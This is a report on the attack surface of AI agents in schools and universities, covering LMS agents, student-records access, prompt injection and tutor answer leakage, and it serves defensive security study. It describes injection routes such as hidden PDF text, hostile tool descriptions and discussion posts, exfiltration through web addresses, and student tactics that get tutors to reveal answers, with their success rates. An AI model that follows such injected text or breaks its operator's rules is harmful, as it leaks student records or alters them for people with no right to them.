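# The attack surface of AI agents with tools, files and databases in education

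## AI agents in schools and universities and what they can reach

Schools and universities have begun to connect large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the software that holds their courses and student records. Much of that material is in a learning management system (LMS) such as Canvas, Moodle or Schoology, where teachers post assignments and students hand in work, exchange messages and see their grades. A model that can read or change data in an LMS has a larger attack surface than one that only chats, because an attacker has more points at which to put something into the system or get something out of it.

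### From chatbot to agent

A plain chatbot takes in text and returns text. If a teacher asks it which students are falling behind, it can use only what she pastes into the conversation. Kamalov, Santandreu Calonge and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI in Education*, define an AI agent as a system in which an LLM determines the control flow of an application and interacts with its environment to reach a goal. Here, an LLM agent means an LLM that runs in a loop and can call tools and read their results before it answers.

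Suppose a teacher asks an agent in her LMS which students scored below 70% on last week's quiz. Software around the model first assembles the context, all the text the model reads at one step: the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the teacher's question. The model cannot open the gradebook itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and specifies the details (here the course, the quiz and a request for scores). Ordinary software carries out the call, ideally after checking that this teacher may see those scores, and adds the result to the context as text. The model then reads the context again and either answers or makes another call, perhaps to draft a message to those students. *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education* (Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle as a loop of perception,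 decision and action.

One common kind of lookup is retrieval from course documents. When a student asks when the lab report is due, software searches the course files for relevant passages and adds the syllabus paragraph with the date to the agent's context. Other tools belong to other companies' products, and the industry has largely settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the standard by which agents find and call them. Wooclap's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026) describes how a teacher working in Canvas could ask the Canvas agent for a set of interactive questions, which the agent would create in Wooclap, a tool for live classroom questions. In July 2026, Wooclap planned to release this integration by the end of September.

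Instructions, questions, documents and tool results all reach the model as text, which makes prompt injection possible. In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to make the model break its operator's rules. A student might give an AI maths tutor a false story about who he is to try to get the full solution, which the tutor has been told to withhold. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the model inside content it reads. A student might put a sentence addressed to the model in a discussion post. When the teacher later asks the agent to summarise the discussion, that sentence enters the model's context with the rest of the posts, and the teacher may never notice it. Whether the model follows it depends on the model and the software around it.

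### What institutions run in 2026

By one measure, deployment is still limited. *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports an analysis by Instructure, which owns Canvas, of the external tools connected to the LMS. It covered 19.5 million US higher education users between September 2025 and April 2026. The most widely adopted dedicated AI tool, Google Gemini, reached 87,788 users at 211 institutions. That is fewer than one user in 200, and Gemini ranked outside the top 100 tools. The publisher McGraw Hill's tool reached more than 11 million users. An Instructure vice president told Palmer that institutions sign campus-wide deals for AI products but have not yet embedded them in courses. The figures exclude agents that the vendor builds into the LMS itself, which tend to have much more access to it.

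The clearest example is IgniteAI Agent, which Instructure opened to Canvas administrators in January 2026 and then to instructors. By the second launch, administrators at "hundreds of institutions" had used it, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for Instructors in the U.S. and Latin America*. An institution can give access to anyone with an administrator, teacher or course-designer role, but students cannot use it. The agent can reach more than 500 Canvas application programming interfaces (APIs), according to both Constellation Research's *Instructure launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, builds on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) and Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-11* (2026). An API is a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another, so the figure is a rough count of the different things the agent can do.

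According to Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent Availability for Admins*, the agent can find students, view their progress and performance, track submissions and grades, set up quizzes, manage extensions, sort students into groups, send them messages and manage discussion threads. In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, a company engineer who also teaches calculus asks the agent which students scored under 70% on an assignment, has it write a remedial version for those students alone, and then has it message each of them. The messages arrive under his name. Besides the course on the screen, the agent can look into every other course its user can open, including courses from past years.

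According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-23* (2026), before making a change the agent shows the teacher a draft of the action and where it will take effect, and the teacher presses Approve or Reject. It gives a further warning before overwriting existing content. This is a real safeguard, but it mostly covers changes. In the demonstration, the engineer approves new pages, assignments and messages, but mentions no approval for the search that found the low scorers. Repeated approvals also tire people. The engineer describes a job with many steps as "a lot of babysitting" and says the company is working on a way to approve a whole batch at once. That would be more convenient, but it would give the teacher fewer chances to catch one bad step among many good ones.

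Instructure's descriptions of the agent's limits are not quite consistent. *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, a product page, says the agent "can do anything you can do in Canvas". *What IgniteAI Agent Can’t Do* says that, by design, the agent will not act outside the user's permissions or modify grades in the Gradebook, even though most teachers can modify grades themselves. The more specific statement is probably the better guide, but that page does not explain how Instructure enforces the rule about grades. If Canvas's own software blocks the change, the rule is a boundary, meaning a limit that holds whatever text the model reads. If the model merely has instructions to refuse, the rule works only when the model follows them.

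Other limits on the same list are temporary, as Instructure says the agent cannot yet do bulk work across many courses, work with uploaded files or link to outside products. By the company's July 2026 conference, the agent could restructure modules across 50 courses at once, and links to outside products through MCP were under way, according to ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026). (Instructure paid the ListEdTech author's travel costs.) A school that assessed the agent's risks in January would therefore have assessed a noticeably less capable product.

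IgniteAI Agent mainly serves teachers. Sudarshan and colleagues distinguish teaching agents like this one from institutional agents, which serve administrators, and learning agents, which serve students. There are commercial products of all three types.

PowerSchool, which sells software to school districts, offers an institutional agent that works directly on a database. A staff member types a question in plain English, and the agent writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, runs it and summarises the result. PowerSchool's *Introducing Connected Intelligence PowerBuddy for Data Analysis* presents the tool as meant for technology leaders and IT teams, who spend hours on data requests from superintendents and principals. Universities have similar projects intended for more of their staff. The system in EDUCAUSE's *Democratizing Data* (2026), a conference session, lets nontechnical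 staff in every department query the student information system, which holds enrolment, financial and academic records, within the permissions of their role. These permissions matter more when more staff can use the system, because a smaller share of them have a legitimate reason to see the whole database.

Ellucian, which supplies student-records software to universities, embeds agents in the records system to carry out administrative work. According to ListEdTech's *The Future of HigherEd*, staff can resolve holds or process changes by conversing with these agents. A hold is a block on a student's account, often over an unpaid bill or a missing form, that can prevent the student from registering. An error by an agent that resolves holds can therefore change whether someone enrols, whereas an error by PowerSchool's tool produces a report that is wrong or reveals too much.

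The products for students look more modest. PowerSchool released a tutor inside its Schoology LMS in 2024, which THE Journal's *PowerSchool Releases AI-Powered Tools for Students, Admins* (2024) describes as a chatbot that automatically has information on each student's assignments, grade level and reading ability. Instructure is developing Athena, a study coach that draws on the student's own Canvas assignments and deadlines. Some student-facing agents also serve people without an account. EAB's *Navigate360 AI FAQ for Partners* (2025) mentions an AI "navigator" for students and website visitors, and a separate suite of assistants for staff.

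### Who may see the records

The main US law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which covers schools and universities that receive federal education funds. It gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records and transfers that right to the student at 18 or on entry to college. It also forbids institutions to release identifiable information from those records without written consent. The exception most relevant to software lets an institution share a record without consent with school officials who have a "legitimate educational interest" in it. A contractor can count as a school official if it does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school keeps direct control over its use of the records.

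The table applies that rule to the records the agents above can reach. It is simplified, because FERPA has other exceptions and state law often adds to FERPA's requirements.

| Record | Who may ordinarily see it | How an agent comes to touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions and grades | The student; the parents of a school pupil under 18; staff who teach, grade or advise that student | IgniteAI Agent tracks both and can pick out students by score |
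| Messages | The sender and the recipients; if the school keeps a message as part of a student's record, also that student and staff with an educational reason | IgniteAI Agent drafts and sends messages and manages conversation threads |
| Disability accommodations | The student; the parents of a school pupil under 18; disability staff; teachers, as far as they must put the accommodation into practice | IgniteAI Agent manages extensions and exceptions, and extra time for one named student can reveal an accommodation |
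| Enrolment records | The student; the parents of a school pupil under 18; registry, advising and financial aid staff who need them; anyone at all, for items the school has declared public "directory information", unless the family or student has opted out | Ellucian's agents resolve holds and process changes; reporting tools query the records |

FERPA ties access to student records to a person's reason for looking. Most software ties it to a role instead, through role-based access control, which grants one set of rights to every teacher, another to every registrar and so on. A Canvas administrator may have the technical right to open every course on campus, but that doesn't give her an educational reason to read about one student's extra exam time. Before agents, the effort of clicking through hundreds of courses limited how often administrators saw records they had no educational reason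 to read. An agent with the administrator's rights can retrieve those records in seconds in answer to a loosely worded question, even if nobody intends any harm.

The agent's chat history also stores students' names and scores when a teacher asks about struggling students. An Instructure product manager estimated in the demonstration that the company currently keeps these chats for about two years.

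### What needs protection

An attack on an education agent can expose student records, corrupt grades and other records, or change the rules a tutor follows when teaching.

An agent can expose information to people with no right to it through what it sends as well as what it looks up. In Instructure's demonstration, the message to students who scored under 70% goes to each of them separately. A single group message would show each student who else had scored that low, and no later correction could undo the disclosure. Attackers can also get student data without an agent. In May 2026, according to ListEdTech, an attacker extracted data from Canvas after planting code in a support ticket. An agent adds a route that uses ordinary language, so someone who cannot write code can try it.

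The integrity of grades and records depends on more than the numbers in the gradebook. IgniteAI Agent may be unable to edit a grade, but it can move a due date, grant an extension, change a quiz or set how many points an assignment carries, and any of these can alter a student's final mark. Outside the LMS, the records at risk include holds and enrolments. Unlike leaks, these mistakes can usually be reversed, but staff have to notice them first, and a single changed deadline among several hundred is easy to miss.

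A tutor's teaching rules are the least familiar of the three things to defend. A school may want a tutor to give hints before answers, keep to the course material, or refuse help during a test. Athena, for instance, is meant to produce practice quizzes and study guides and to avoid simply handing over answers. The student using the tutor has the strongest motive to break such rules, and can do so without seeing anyone else's data or altering any record. The student then loses the practice the exercise was supposed to give. Permission checks are of little use against this, because the student is allowed to use the tutor, and the tutor can break its rules just by writing the wrong text.

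## How the loop of query, retrieval, response and feedback enlarges the attack surface

Fawzi, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) built a feedback tutor at EPFL, a Swiss university, and ran it in a first-year course in discrete mathematics. Their paper, *REFINE*, describes the agent's loop step by step. Thirty-nine students used the tutor in class. During exam preparation it produced another 362 feedback reports, and 99 of these led to follow-up conversations.

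### One pass through the loop

A student uploads a handwritten solution. One model transcribes it, and the student can correct the transcription before submitting the work. A second model compares the work with a reference solution and writes a feedback report. A third checks that report against a rubric and sends weak parts back for revision. The agent's own loop starts when the student asks a question about the report.

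Call the question *u* and the report *f*. At step *i* the agent writes some reasoning, *rᵢ*, and proposes a tool call, *tᵢ*. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns an observation, *oᵢ*, or an error message that prompts the agent to try again. The next piece of reasoning depends on *u*, *f* and all the earlier reasoning and observations. When the agent has enough evidence, or reaches a set limit, it writes its answer, *a*. A complete run looks like this:

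(*u*, *f*, *r₀*, *t₀*, *o₀*, *r₁*, *t₁*, *o₁*, …, *rₙ*, *a*)

Suppose a student asks why her induction step was wrong. The agent might reason that it needs the course's definition of structural induction (*r₀*), search the lecture slides (*t₀*), receive a passage (*o₀*), decide that the passage is enough (*r₁*) and explain the mistake (*a*).

| Step | Who can influence the text | What the step can change |
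|---|---|---|
| Transcribed solution | The student, who writes it and can edit the transcription | The feedback report |
| Report *f* | The student, through the solution; course staff, through the task and the reference solution | Every later step of the conversation, because each one includes *f* |
| Question *u* | The student | What the agent looks for |
| Reasoning *r* and tool call *t* | Anyone whose text is already in the context | In REFINE, which material comes back; in an agent with more powerful tools, a deadline, a message or a record |
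| Observation *o* | Whoever wrote what the tool returns, here mainly textbook authors and the teaching team | All later reasoning and tool calls |
| Answer *a* | Anyone whose text is in the context | What the student believes and asks next |

The answer and the report also feed back into the system through the student. In the classroom study, students discussed a part of the proof 89% of the time when the report had highlighted it and 51% of the time when it had not. A corrupted report would therefore probably steer the student's next question, which enters the context as *u*.

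REFINE's tools are read-only. They search course materials, look up which topics depend on which, and explain how study habits affect results. Hostile text might cause bad feedback or make the model that writes the report reveal the reference solution, but it could not change a grade or send a message. Most of the added danger in other education agents comes from letting the same loop read more sources and take more actions.

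### Four premises, tested

The argument that the loop enlarges the attack surface has four premises:

1. The model reads instructions and data in one stream of text.
2. Tool results re-enter that stream.
3. The model's output acts with rights that somebody has delegated to it.
4. Results can stay in storage, where the same agent or another one reads them again.

If the first three are true, a person who can only write text may be able to cause an action they have no right to take. Storage lets the effect last beyond the conversation.

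*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the vulnerability to applications that combine developers' instructions with other people's data in a single stream and have no reliable way to keep the two apart. Better models may learn to tell them apart, and AI companies already train models to give less weight to instructions that arrive in tool results. This has worked quite well. Fixed, pre-written attacks had largely stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

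The same Google DeepMind team then tried a more capable attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's task and the last tool result contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent makes a specific tool call unrelated to that task. In one scenario, the attacker tries to get an agent that has just booked a tutoring session to log someone's blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams, shared notes on what worked and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 of the 100 scenarios through 150 tries and in 66 through all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 and then 10. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted in one.

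These conditions were harsh because Google had switched off the protections that normally surround its models, the attackers received a score after every try, and the actions they wanted were mostly harmless, so a model had little reason to refuse them as dangerous. When its reasoning was hidden, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every weaker attacker in at least 96% of scenarios over 150 tries. When one of those attackers, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read the reasoning, Argon resisted in 92%. Better models reduce the risk, but they also make better attackers. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 34% against Gemini 4 Argon. Schools also may not be running the most robust models. EPFL, for example, chose small open models for REFINE, partly for cost and privacy.

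Tool results re-enter the stream by design, but a hostile result has no effect if the agent finishes before reading it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested this with 20 simulated office tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, followed hostile instructions in 60% of runs when they came in the first tool result, 20% when they came in the second, 10% in the third and never in the fourth or fifth. The rate fell mainly because the agent had often stopped by then. It reached the second result in only 7 of 20 runs, and followed the instructions in 4 of those 7. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed them, partly because it often answered without calling any tools. REFINE averaged about 1.2 tool calls per question in offline tests, so it would read few results that could contain hostile instructions, whereas a teacher's agent that summarises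 200 discussion posts has to read all of them.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on the rights delegated to the agent. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that ends up using them for someone who lacks them. For example, a student who cannot extend her own deadline could get her teacher's agent to extend it by placing an instruction in text the agent reads.

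Designers also have the most control over this premise. In a small pilot, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) measured a 14.8% attack success rate in one configuration and 0% in another that showed the agent only about 2.4 tools at a time, usually because the tool the attacker wanted was not available. The weak point was the model that chose which tools to show. When a hostile tool's description included an instruction to select it every time, the model did so in all 39 tasks. A short tool list therefore protects well only if ordinary software or a person draws it up.

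Storage varies most from one system to another. REFINE's report is a mild case because this early text shapes only one conversation. Hostile text can spread much further through an agent that keeps notes on students or writes to a course page that other agents read, and it can take effect after the attacker has left.

### Are course materials safe because teachers choose them?

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) excludes indirect injection from a study of programming tutors, partly because such tutors mostly handle students' own questions and retrieve from trusted textbooks and problem sets. This seems right for REFINE's search tool. An attacker would have to get text into the textbook, syllabus, slides or exercises, and that text would then have to rank among the passages the search returns. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes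 this second step as the bottleneck for indirect injection.

An agent inside an LMS reads submissions, discussion posts and messages that students write and that usually nobody vets first. If the teacher asks for a summary of every post, the agent reads them all, so an attacker doesn't need to rank highly in a search. Even careful vetting can miss an attack, because a teacher who approves a PDF checks what she can see, and attackers have hidden instructions in white text on a white background. Maiorano calls defence against indirect injection a critical direction for future work as tutors become more closely connected to LMSs.

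### Why each added tool multiplies the risk

A hypothetical course assistant has four tools that read (course files, submissions, discussion posts and web pages) and three that act (change a deadline, edit a course page and move a student to another group). Text from any of the four sources might trigger any of the three actions, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 paths from source to action. If the school adds a messaging tool that reads and sends messages, there are five sources and four actions, or 5 × 4 = 20 paths. Of the eight new paths, only the one from an incoming message to an outgoing one involves no other tool, so the school cannot assess the messaging tool in isolation.

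*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, describes how a database tool and an email tool can together send confidential records to an outsider, even if each complies with every security policy. The tools can come from different suppliers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) tested attacks on ten chains of MCP tools, nine of which it formed by randomly pairing tools from different servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent.

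Counting paths can overstate the danger, because some paths are useless to an attacker and a larger toolset can disrupt an attack. In *SEAL* (2026), researchers tuned attack text against a small model with three tools, and it failed completely when the model had 20. After they tuned it on larger toolsets, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time with 20 tools. So a large toolset mostly hinders attackers who have not tuned their text on a similar one. Schools that buy the same product probably have similar toolsets, which would make that tuning easier.

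Repetition also makes a successful attack more likely. If, again purely for illustration, each hostile reading has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that 50 of them all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If the same model reads the same post 50 times, the attack will tend to succeed or fail on all the readings together, and the overall chance of success could stay close to 2%. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, and the success rate had reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts at the same rate would have passed that level within ten. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

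Attackers who learn from their failures, by contrast, raise the chance of success. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios within 150 tries. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded in about 26 by the 320th try, but they succeeded in 34. This fits the idea that the attacking agents improved as they went, although 100 scenarios provide only weak evidence. The 64% could therefore be too high or too low for a real school. Even so, each additional reading of hostile content can only add to the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

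### The lethal trifecta in a course assistant

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions an attacker needs to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent that meets all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and deliver it. The channel for sending data out is often hard to spot. For example, an agent that can load an image or open a web page can leak data in the web address it requests.

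Schneier's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) describes such an attack on Notion, a workplace product for notes and documents. A PDF contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect clients' names and revenues, add them to a web address and search for that address, which would send the data to the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* reports a broader test by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg, in which one manipulated web page was enough to make some agents leak an internal secret. The researchers tried 1,068 variations of the attack on each model. Nearly all of them failed on some models, but many succeeded on others, and larger models were not reliably safer.

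The reasoning from these business settings also applies to a course assistant that looks up grades, summarises discussion posts and sends messages. The grades are private, the posts are untrusted, and a message can carry data out. Insider attacks matter more here than in the business examples, because the attacker may be a student with an account in the LMS. The assistant could then leak the data in a message to the student's own inbox or a comment on the student's own submission, without the data ever leaving the LMS. Willison notes that vendors have usually responded to these attacks by blocking the route out. In a school, blocking outside web addresses would leave the internal routes open.

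Instructure's IgniteAI Agent can view student performance, manage discussion threads and send messages, so it appears to have all three abilities without any outside connection. The teacher's approval of each message is therefore an important safeguard, but it works only if she reads the message and checks who will receive it.

Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, but it does not necessarily protect the integrity of records. If an agent reads a hostile post and can change deadlines, the post can get a deadline moved even when the agent can neither access private data nor send data out.

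### Mapping causes to harmful effects

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) surveys a wider range of attacks on agents, drawing mostly on research from 2023 to 2025. It represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a stage, such as a web page, the model's context or a tool, and each arrow means that one stage can influence the next. An attack is a path from text the attacker controls to a harmful action. Some harms, such as gaining extra permissions or planting something that lasts, mainly make further attacks possible, while others, such as leaked data or fraud, are the attacker's goal.

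The table simplifies five of the survey's eight entry points. The examples in the last column apply them to education.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Harms | Possible example in a course assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content | A way to type to the agent or write something it reads | Leaked data, broken rules, unauthorised actions | A discussion post leads the agent to send out grades |
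| Search index | The ability to add or change documents | Leaked data, wrong answers, lasting control | A planted handout distorts answers for the rest of term |
| Tools | A tool with weak checks on its inputs | Broken rules, unauthorised actions, wasted resources | A request about one student's deadline changes the whole class's |
| Connected services | A login with more rights than the task needs | Leaked data, unauthorised actions, wasted resources, fraud | The agent forwards a class list through its email connection |
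| Memory | A store that the agent can write to | Leaked data, broken rules, lasting control | A false note about a student shapes later advice |

The survey also proposes a measure called privilege-escalation distance, the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action. In a course assistant, the shortest route might run from a submission to the model's context, then to a tool call, then to a sent message, a distance of three. A longer distance should mean more obstacles for the attacker.

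The measure is useful for finding the most exposed route, but it is crude. It doesn't account for the number of routes, so the assistant with 20 paths could score the same as the one with 12. By default, it also gives every arrow the same length, however easily an attack can cross it. A filter, which tries to recognise hostile text, makes an arrow harder to cross, while a boundary removes it.

### How much of the evidence comes from education

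No published study appears to have carried out an end-to-end attack on a working education agent with tools, student files and a live database, so the evidence for education comes from studies of the separate components. Maiorano (2026) and *GradingAttack* (2026) both note this gap. *GradingAttack* found LLM graders highly vulnerable to attack and describes the security of educational agents in general as "largely unexplored".

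The closest example is a mock university system built at Cal Poly Pomona for *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025). Seven agents handled jobs such as advising, registration and financial services, with access to web search, a tool for running code and a database of invented students. The researchers tried 13 attacks on five models in two agent frameworks, the software that coordinates the agents, making 130 tests. The agents refused in 41.5% of them. The rate was 52.3% in one framework and 30.8% in the other, although most attacks were also worded differently in the two.

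The other 58.5% of attacks would not necessarily have reached student records. Seven of the 13 attacks only asked the agents to reveal their instructions, their tools or the other agents in the system. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if an agent attempted it but other software blocked it. All five models are now well out of date. Only one attack hid instructions in content for the agents to read. It used a news article rather than a student's submission, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 tests.

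## Students who instruct the agent directly, and what filters stop

Twelve of the 13 attacks on the mock university at Cal Poly Pomona came from the person typing to the agents. In education, that person is usually a student with a valid login. Maiorano contrasts this with business systems, where attacks often come from outside. In Maiorano's threat model, the attacker is a student with a deadline who can type into the tutor's normal input box but cannot see the tutor's settings or hidden instructions. Such a student needs very little technical skill.

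The student may want the answer to an exercise, the hidden prompt (the operator's instructions to the model, which users do not normally see) or somebody else's data, such as a classmate's grade. Less obviously, the student may want the tutor to confirm a solution they already have. If the tutor confirms or rejects every guess, a patient student will eventually get the answer.

### Breaking a teaching rule or gaining unauthorised access

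A student who talks an AI tutor into writing out a full solution has broken a teaching rule. She loses the practice and, if the work counts towards a mark, gains an unfair advantage. Outside a supervised test, she could probably have got the same answer from another chatbot, so the tutor's answer adds fairly little harm. If she gets an agent to show her a classmate's grades, she has gained unauthorised access, and the disclosure harms the classmate in a way nobody can undo.

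Access rules and teaching rules also need different remedies. Before an agent opens a classmate's record, ordinary software can check whether the student may see it and block the model's request if not. An access rule that exists only in the prompt doesn't guarantee this. Permission checks do not protect teaching rules, and keeping material such as the reference solution out of the context helps only if the model could not produce it alone, as with the questions on an upcoming exam. For everything else, the school depends on the model's behavior and on filters.

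The harm from a leaked prompt depends on what the prompt contains. If it contains only advice on teaching style, the leak does little damage, although it may help the student plan her next attempt. But as Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing Educational LLMs*, a prompt can also contain passwords or the connection details of other systems. Leaking these could lead to unauthorised access, so developers should keep them out of the prompt.

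### How serious are these attacks?

Zahid and colleagues reviewed the literature on attacks against LLMs, sorted the attacks into 50 types and rated how serious each would be in education. They used DREAD, which averages scores from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability (how little skill the attack takes), affected users and discoverability (how easily someone can find the weakness). They rated four types as critical, 32 as high risk and 14 as medium.

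A user can carry out all four critical attack types by typing. Adversarial prompts and direct injection use crafted text to override the model's instructions. Token smuggling disguises forbidden words so that a filter misses them, and a multi-step jailbreak leads the model to break its rules over several messages. Direct injection scored only 5 for damage but 10 on every other criterion, so it ranks at the top more because it is easy and could affect many people than because of how much harm it does.

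The authors call their scores "subjective observations" and expect other experts to score differently. Small disagreements would change the list of critical types, because all four averaged 9 and ten others averaged 8.5. Each average combines five scores set in steps of 2.5, so changing one score by one step could promote any of those ten or demote any of the four. The authors also miscalculate an average for ransomware. They state that raising its reproducibility score from 5 to 10 would lift its average from 7 to 9.5 and make it critical, but the new average would be 8.

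The paper also states that students have used token smuggling to reach exam questions, grades and attendance records, but gives no source. This could work only if the agent had access to records that the student did not. A better word filter might make such an attack less likely, but the underlying fault would be in the agent's permissions.

### Persuading a tutor to give the answer

Experiments give firmer evidence than ratings. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors on 240 maths word problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels. Each tutor's prompt contained the problem, the correct answer to help it give useful hints, and strict instructions never to reveal that answer. The attacker's messages came either from a prepared list or from another model playing a student who wanted the answer.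 A judge model decided whether the tutor had revealed the answer, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 30.

The researchers wrote attack prompts using six techniques and tried them on six tutors. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer, averaged over the tutors.

| Technique | What the student does | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual manipulation | Invents facts or a situation that make it seem necessary to reveal the answer | 74% |
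| Interpersonal influence | Uses praise, rapport or trust | 67% |
| Request shaping | Rewords the request so that giving the answer looks reasonable | 66% |
| Intentional wrong answer | Offers a wrong answer to provoke a correction | 64% |
| Direct request | Demands the answer | 50% |
| Emotional threat | Describes distress, urgency or bad consequences | 47% |

Tutors varied widely around the average for direct requests. Llama 8B gave in to 11% of them and Qwen 32B to 6%, while the other four tutors gave in to between 58% and 80%. Contextual manipulation worked at least half the time on every tutor, including Llama 8B at 51%. Filters that look for blunt demands are therefore of limited use, because some models already resist those demands fairly well and the more effective attacks read like ordinary conversation. Extra training in how to teach did not help much either, as the three tutors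 that had it leaked between 64% and 75% of answers.

These attacks all used prompts from a fixed list. The researchers also prompted a model to play a student who reads the tutor's replies and adapts the attack to them. It usually did worse than the fixed prompts because it kept solving the problem itself. Against the three general-purpose tutors, it worked out the answer from the hints in 61% to 75% of conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on simulated attack conversations about 1,000 other problems. This version rarely solved the problem itself, and it beat the fixed prompts on five of the six tutors.

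| Tutor | Fixed prompts | Prompted adaptive student | Fine-tuned adaptive student | Fine-tuned student, tutor reasons first | Fine-tuned student, other models check and revise the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 40% | 10% | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 14% | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen 32B | 46% | 4% | 70% | 3% | 4% |

The fixed prompts are arguably the more worrying result for schools, because fine-tuning a model takes some expertise, while any student can copy a list of prompts from a friend and work through it. With contextual manipulation, the tutors that leaked did so after about five turns on average.

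The last two columns show two simple defences. In one, the tutor must write down how it will guide the student before replying. In the other, a second model checks each draft for the answer, and a third rewrites any draft that contains it. Both worked very well on Llama 8B and Qwen 32B but much less well on Qwen 7B, perhaps because weaker models are worse at planning and checking. The attacker learned by imitating prompts written in advance, not by searching for ones that beat these defences, so a determined student might get past them more often than the table suggests.

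Programming exercises were harder to protect. Qwen 7B leaked 88% of solutions to the fine-tuned student, and still leaked 41% when it reasoned first. Often the tutor started with guidance, moved on to pseudo-code and fragments, and finally assembled them into a complete program, though each hint along the way might not look like a leak.

All six tutors are small or medium-sized open models that are now well out of date. GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, leaked only 4.58% of answers to the fine-tuned student, but its hints were sometimes too generous. In one conversation it revealed that a whole-number answer lay between 9 and 11, which the researchers did not count as a leak. Size alone does not explain GPT-5's low leak rate, because Qwen 72B leaked 80% of answers, more than the 32B version. The results for small models still matter to institutions that run them, as EPFL does for REFINE.

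### Filters compared on the same messages

A filter can also reject a student's message before the tutor reads it, much as a guard model can screen submissions before an automatic grader sees them. Maiorano compared several filters on 480 English and Brazilian Portuguese messages to a programming tutor, of which 369 were attacks and 111 were honest questions. The attacks included attempts to cancel the tutor's instructions, give it a new role, extract its hidden prompt, or hide a request in an unusual format or code.

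Maiorano's own filter has four layers. One compares the message with 30 word patterns typical of attacks. Another wraps the student's code in markers and checks for attempts to break out of them. A third checks that the model's output has the expected structure, and the last monitors the whole session for repeated blocks and rapid-fire messages. The comparison also included Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that in this test used GPT-4.1 to judge each message.

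The table converts false positive rates into honest questions blocked per 1,000. The brackets give 95% confidence ranges.

| Filter | Attacks let through | Honest questions blocked per 1,000 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns alone | 69.65% | 0 (0 to 27) | 0.03 ms |
| All four layers | 46.34% | 0 (0 to 27) | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 36 (9 to 72) | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 162 (90 to 234) | 1.5 s |
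| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.44% | 0 (0 to 27) | about 1.7 s |

A tutor that blocked 162 of every 1,000 honest questions would be very frustrating to use. Honest questions would also make up a larger share of the blocked messages in a real class than in the benchmark, where 77% of the messages were attacks. If 20 of every 1,000 real messages were attacks, NeMo's balanced setting would block all 20, along with about 159 of the 980 honest questions. Roughly eight of every nine blocked messages would then come from students who had done nothing wrong. The filter might also block beginners more often than other students. NeMo blocked 6 of the 21 honest questions written in the voice of a "curious beginner", although this sample is too small to prove much.

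Maiorano presents the results as a trade-off between stopping attacks, letting honest questions through and answering quickly. Judging by the test's figures, the first two seem to conflict less than this implies. NeMo's permissive setting blocked no honest questions and let through only nine attacks, so it beat the four-layer filter on everything except delay and price (NeMo's balanced setting cost $12.50 per 1,000 messages). With a slightly higher threshold for blocking, Prompt Guard also beat the four-layer filter, letting through 40.65% of attacks and blocking no honest questions. Picking the best setting after seeing the test results makes a filter look better than it is, so a school should expect somewhat worse results. Still, a delay of 1.7 seconds may be acceptable in a tutor that already takes several seconds to write its answer.

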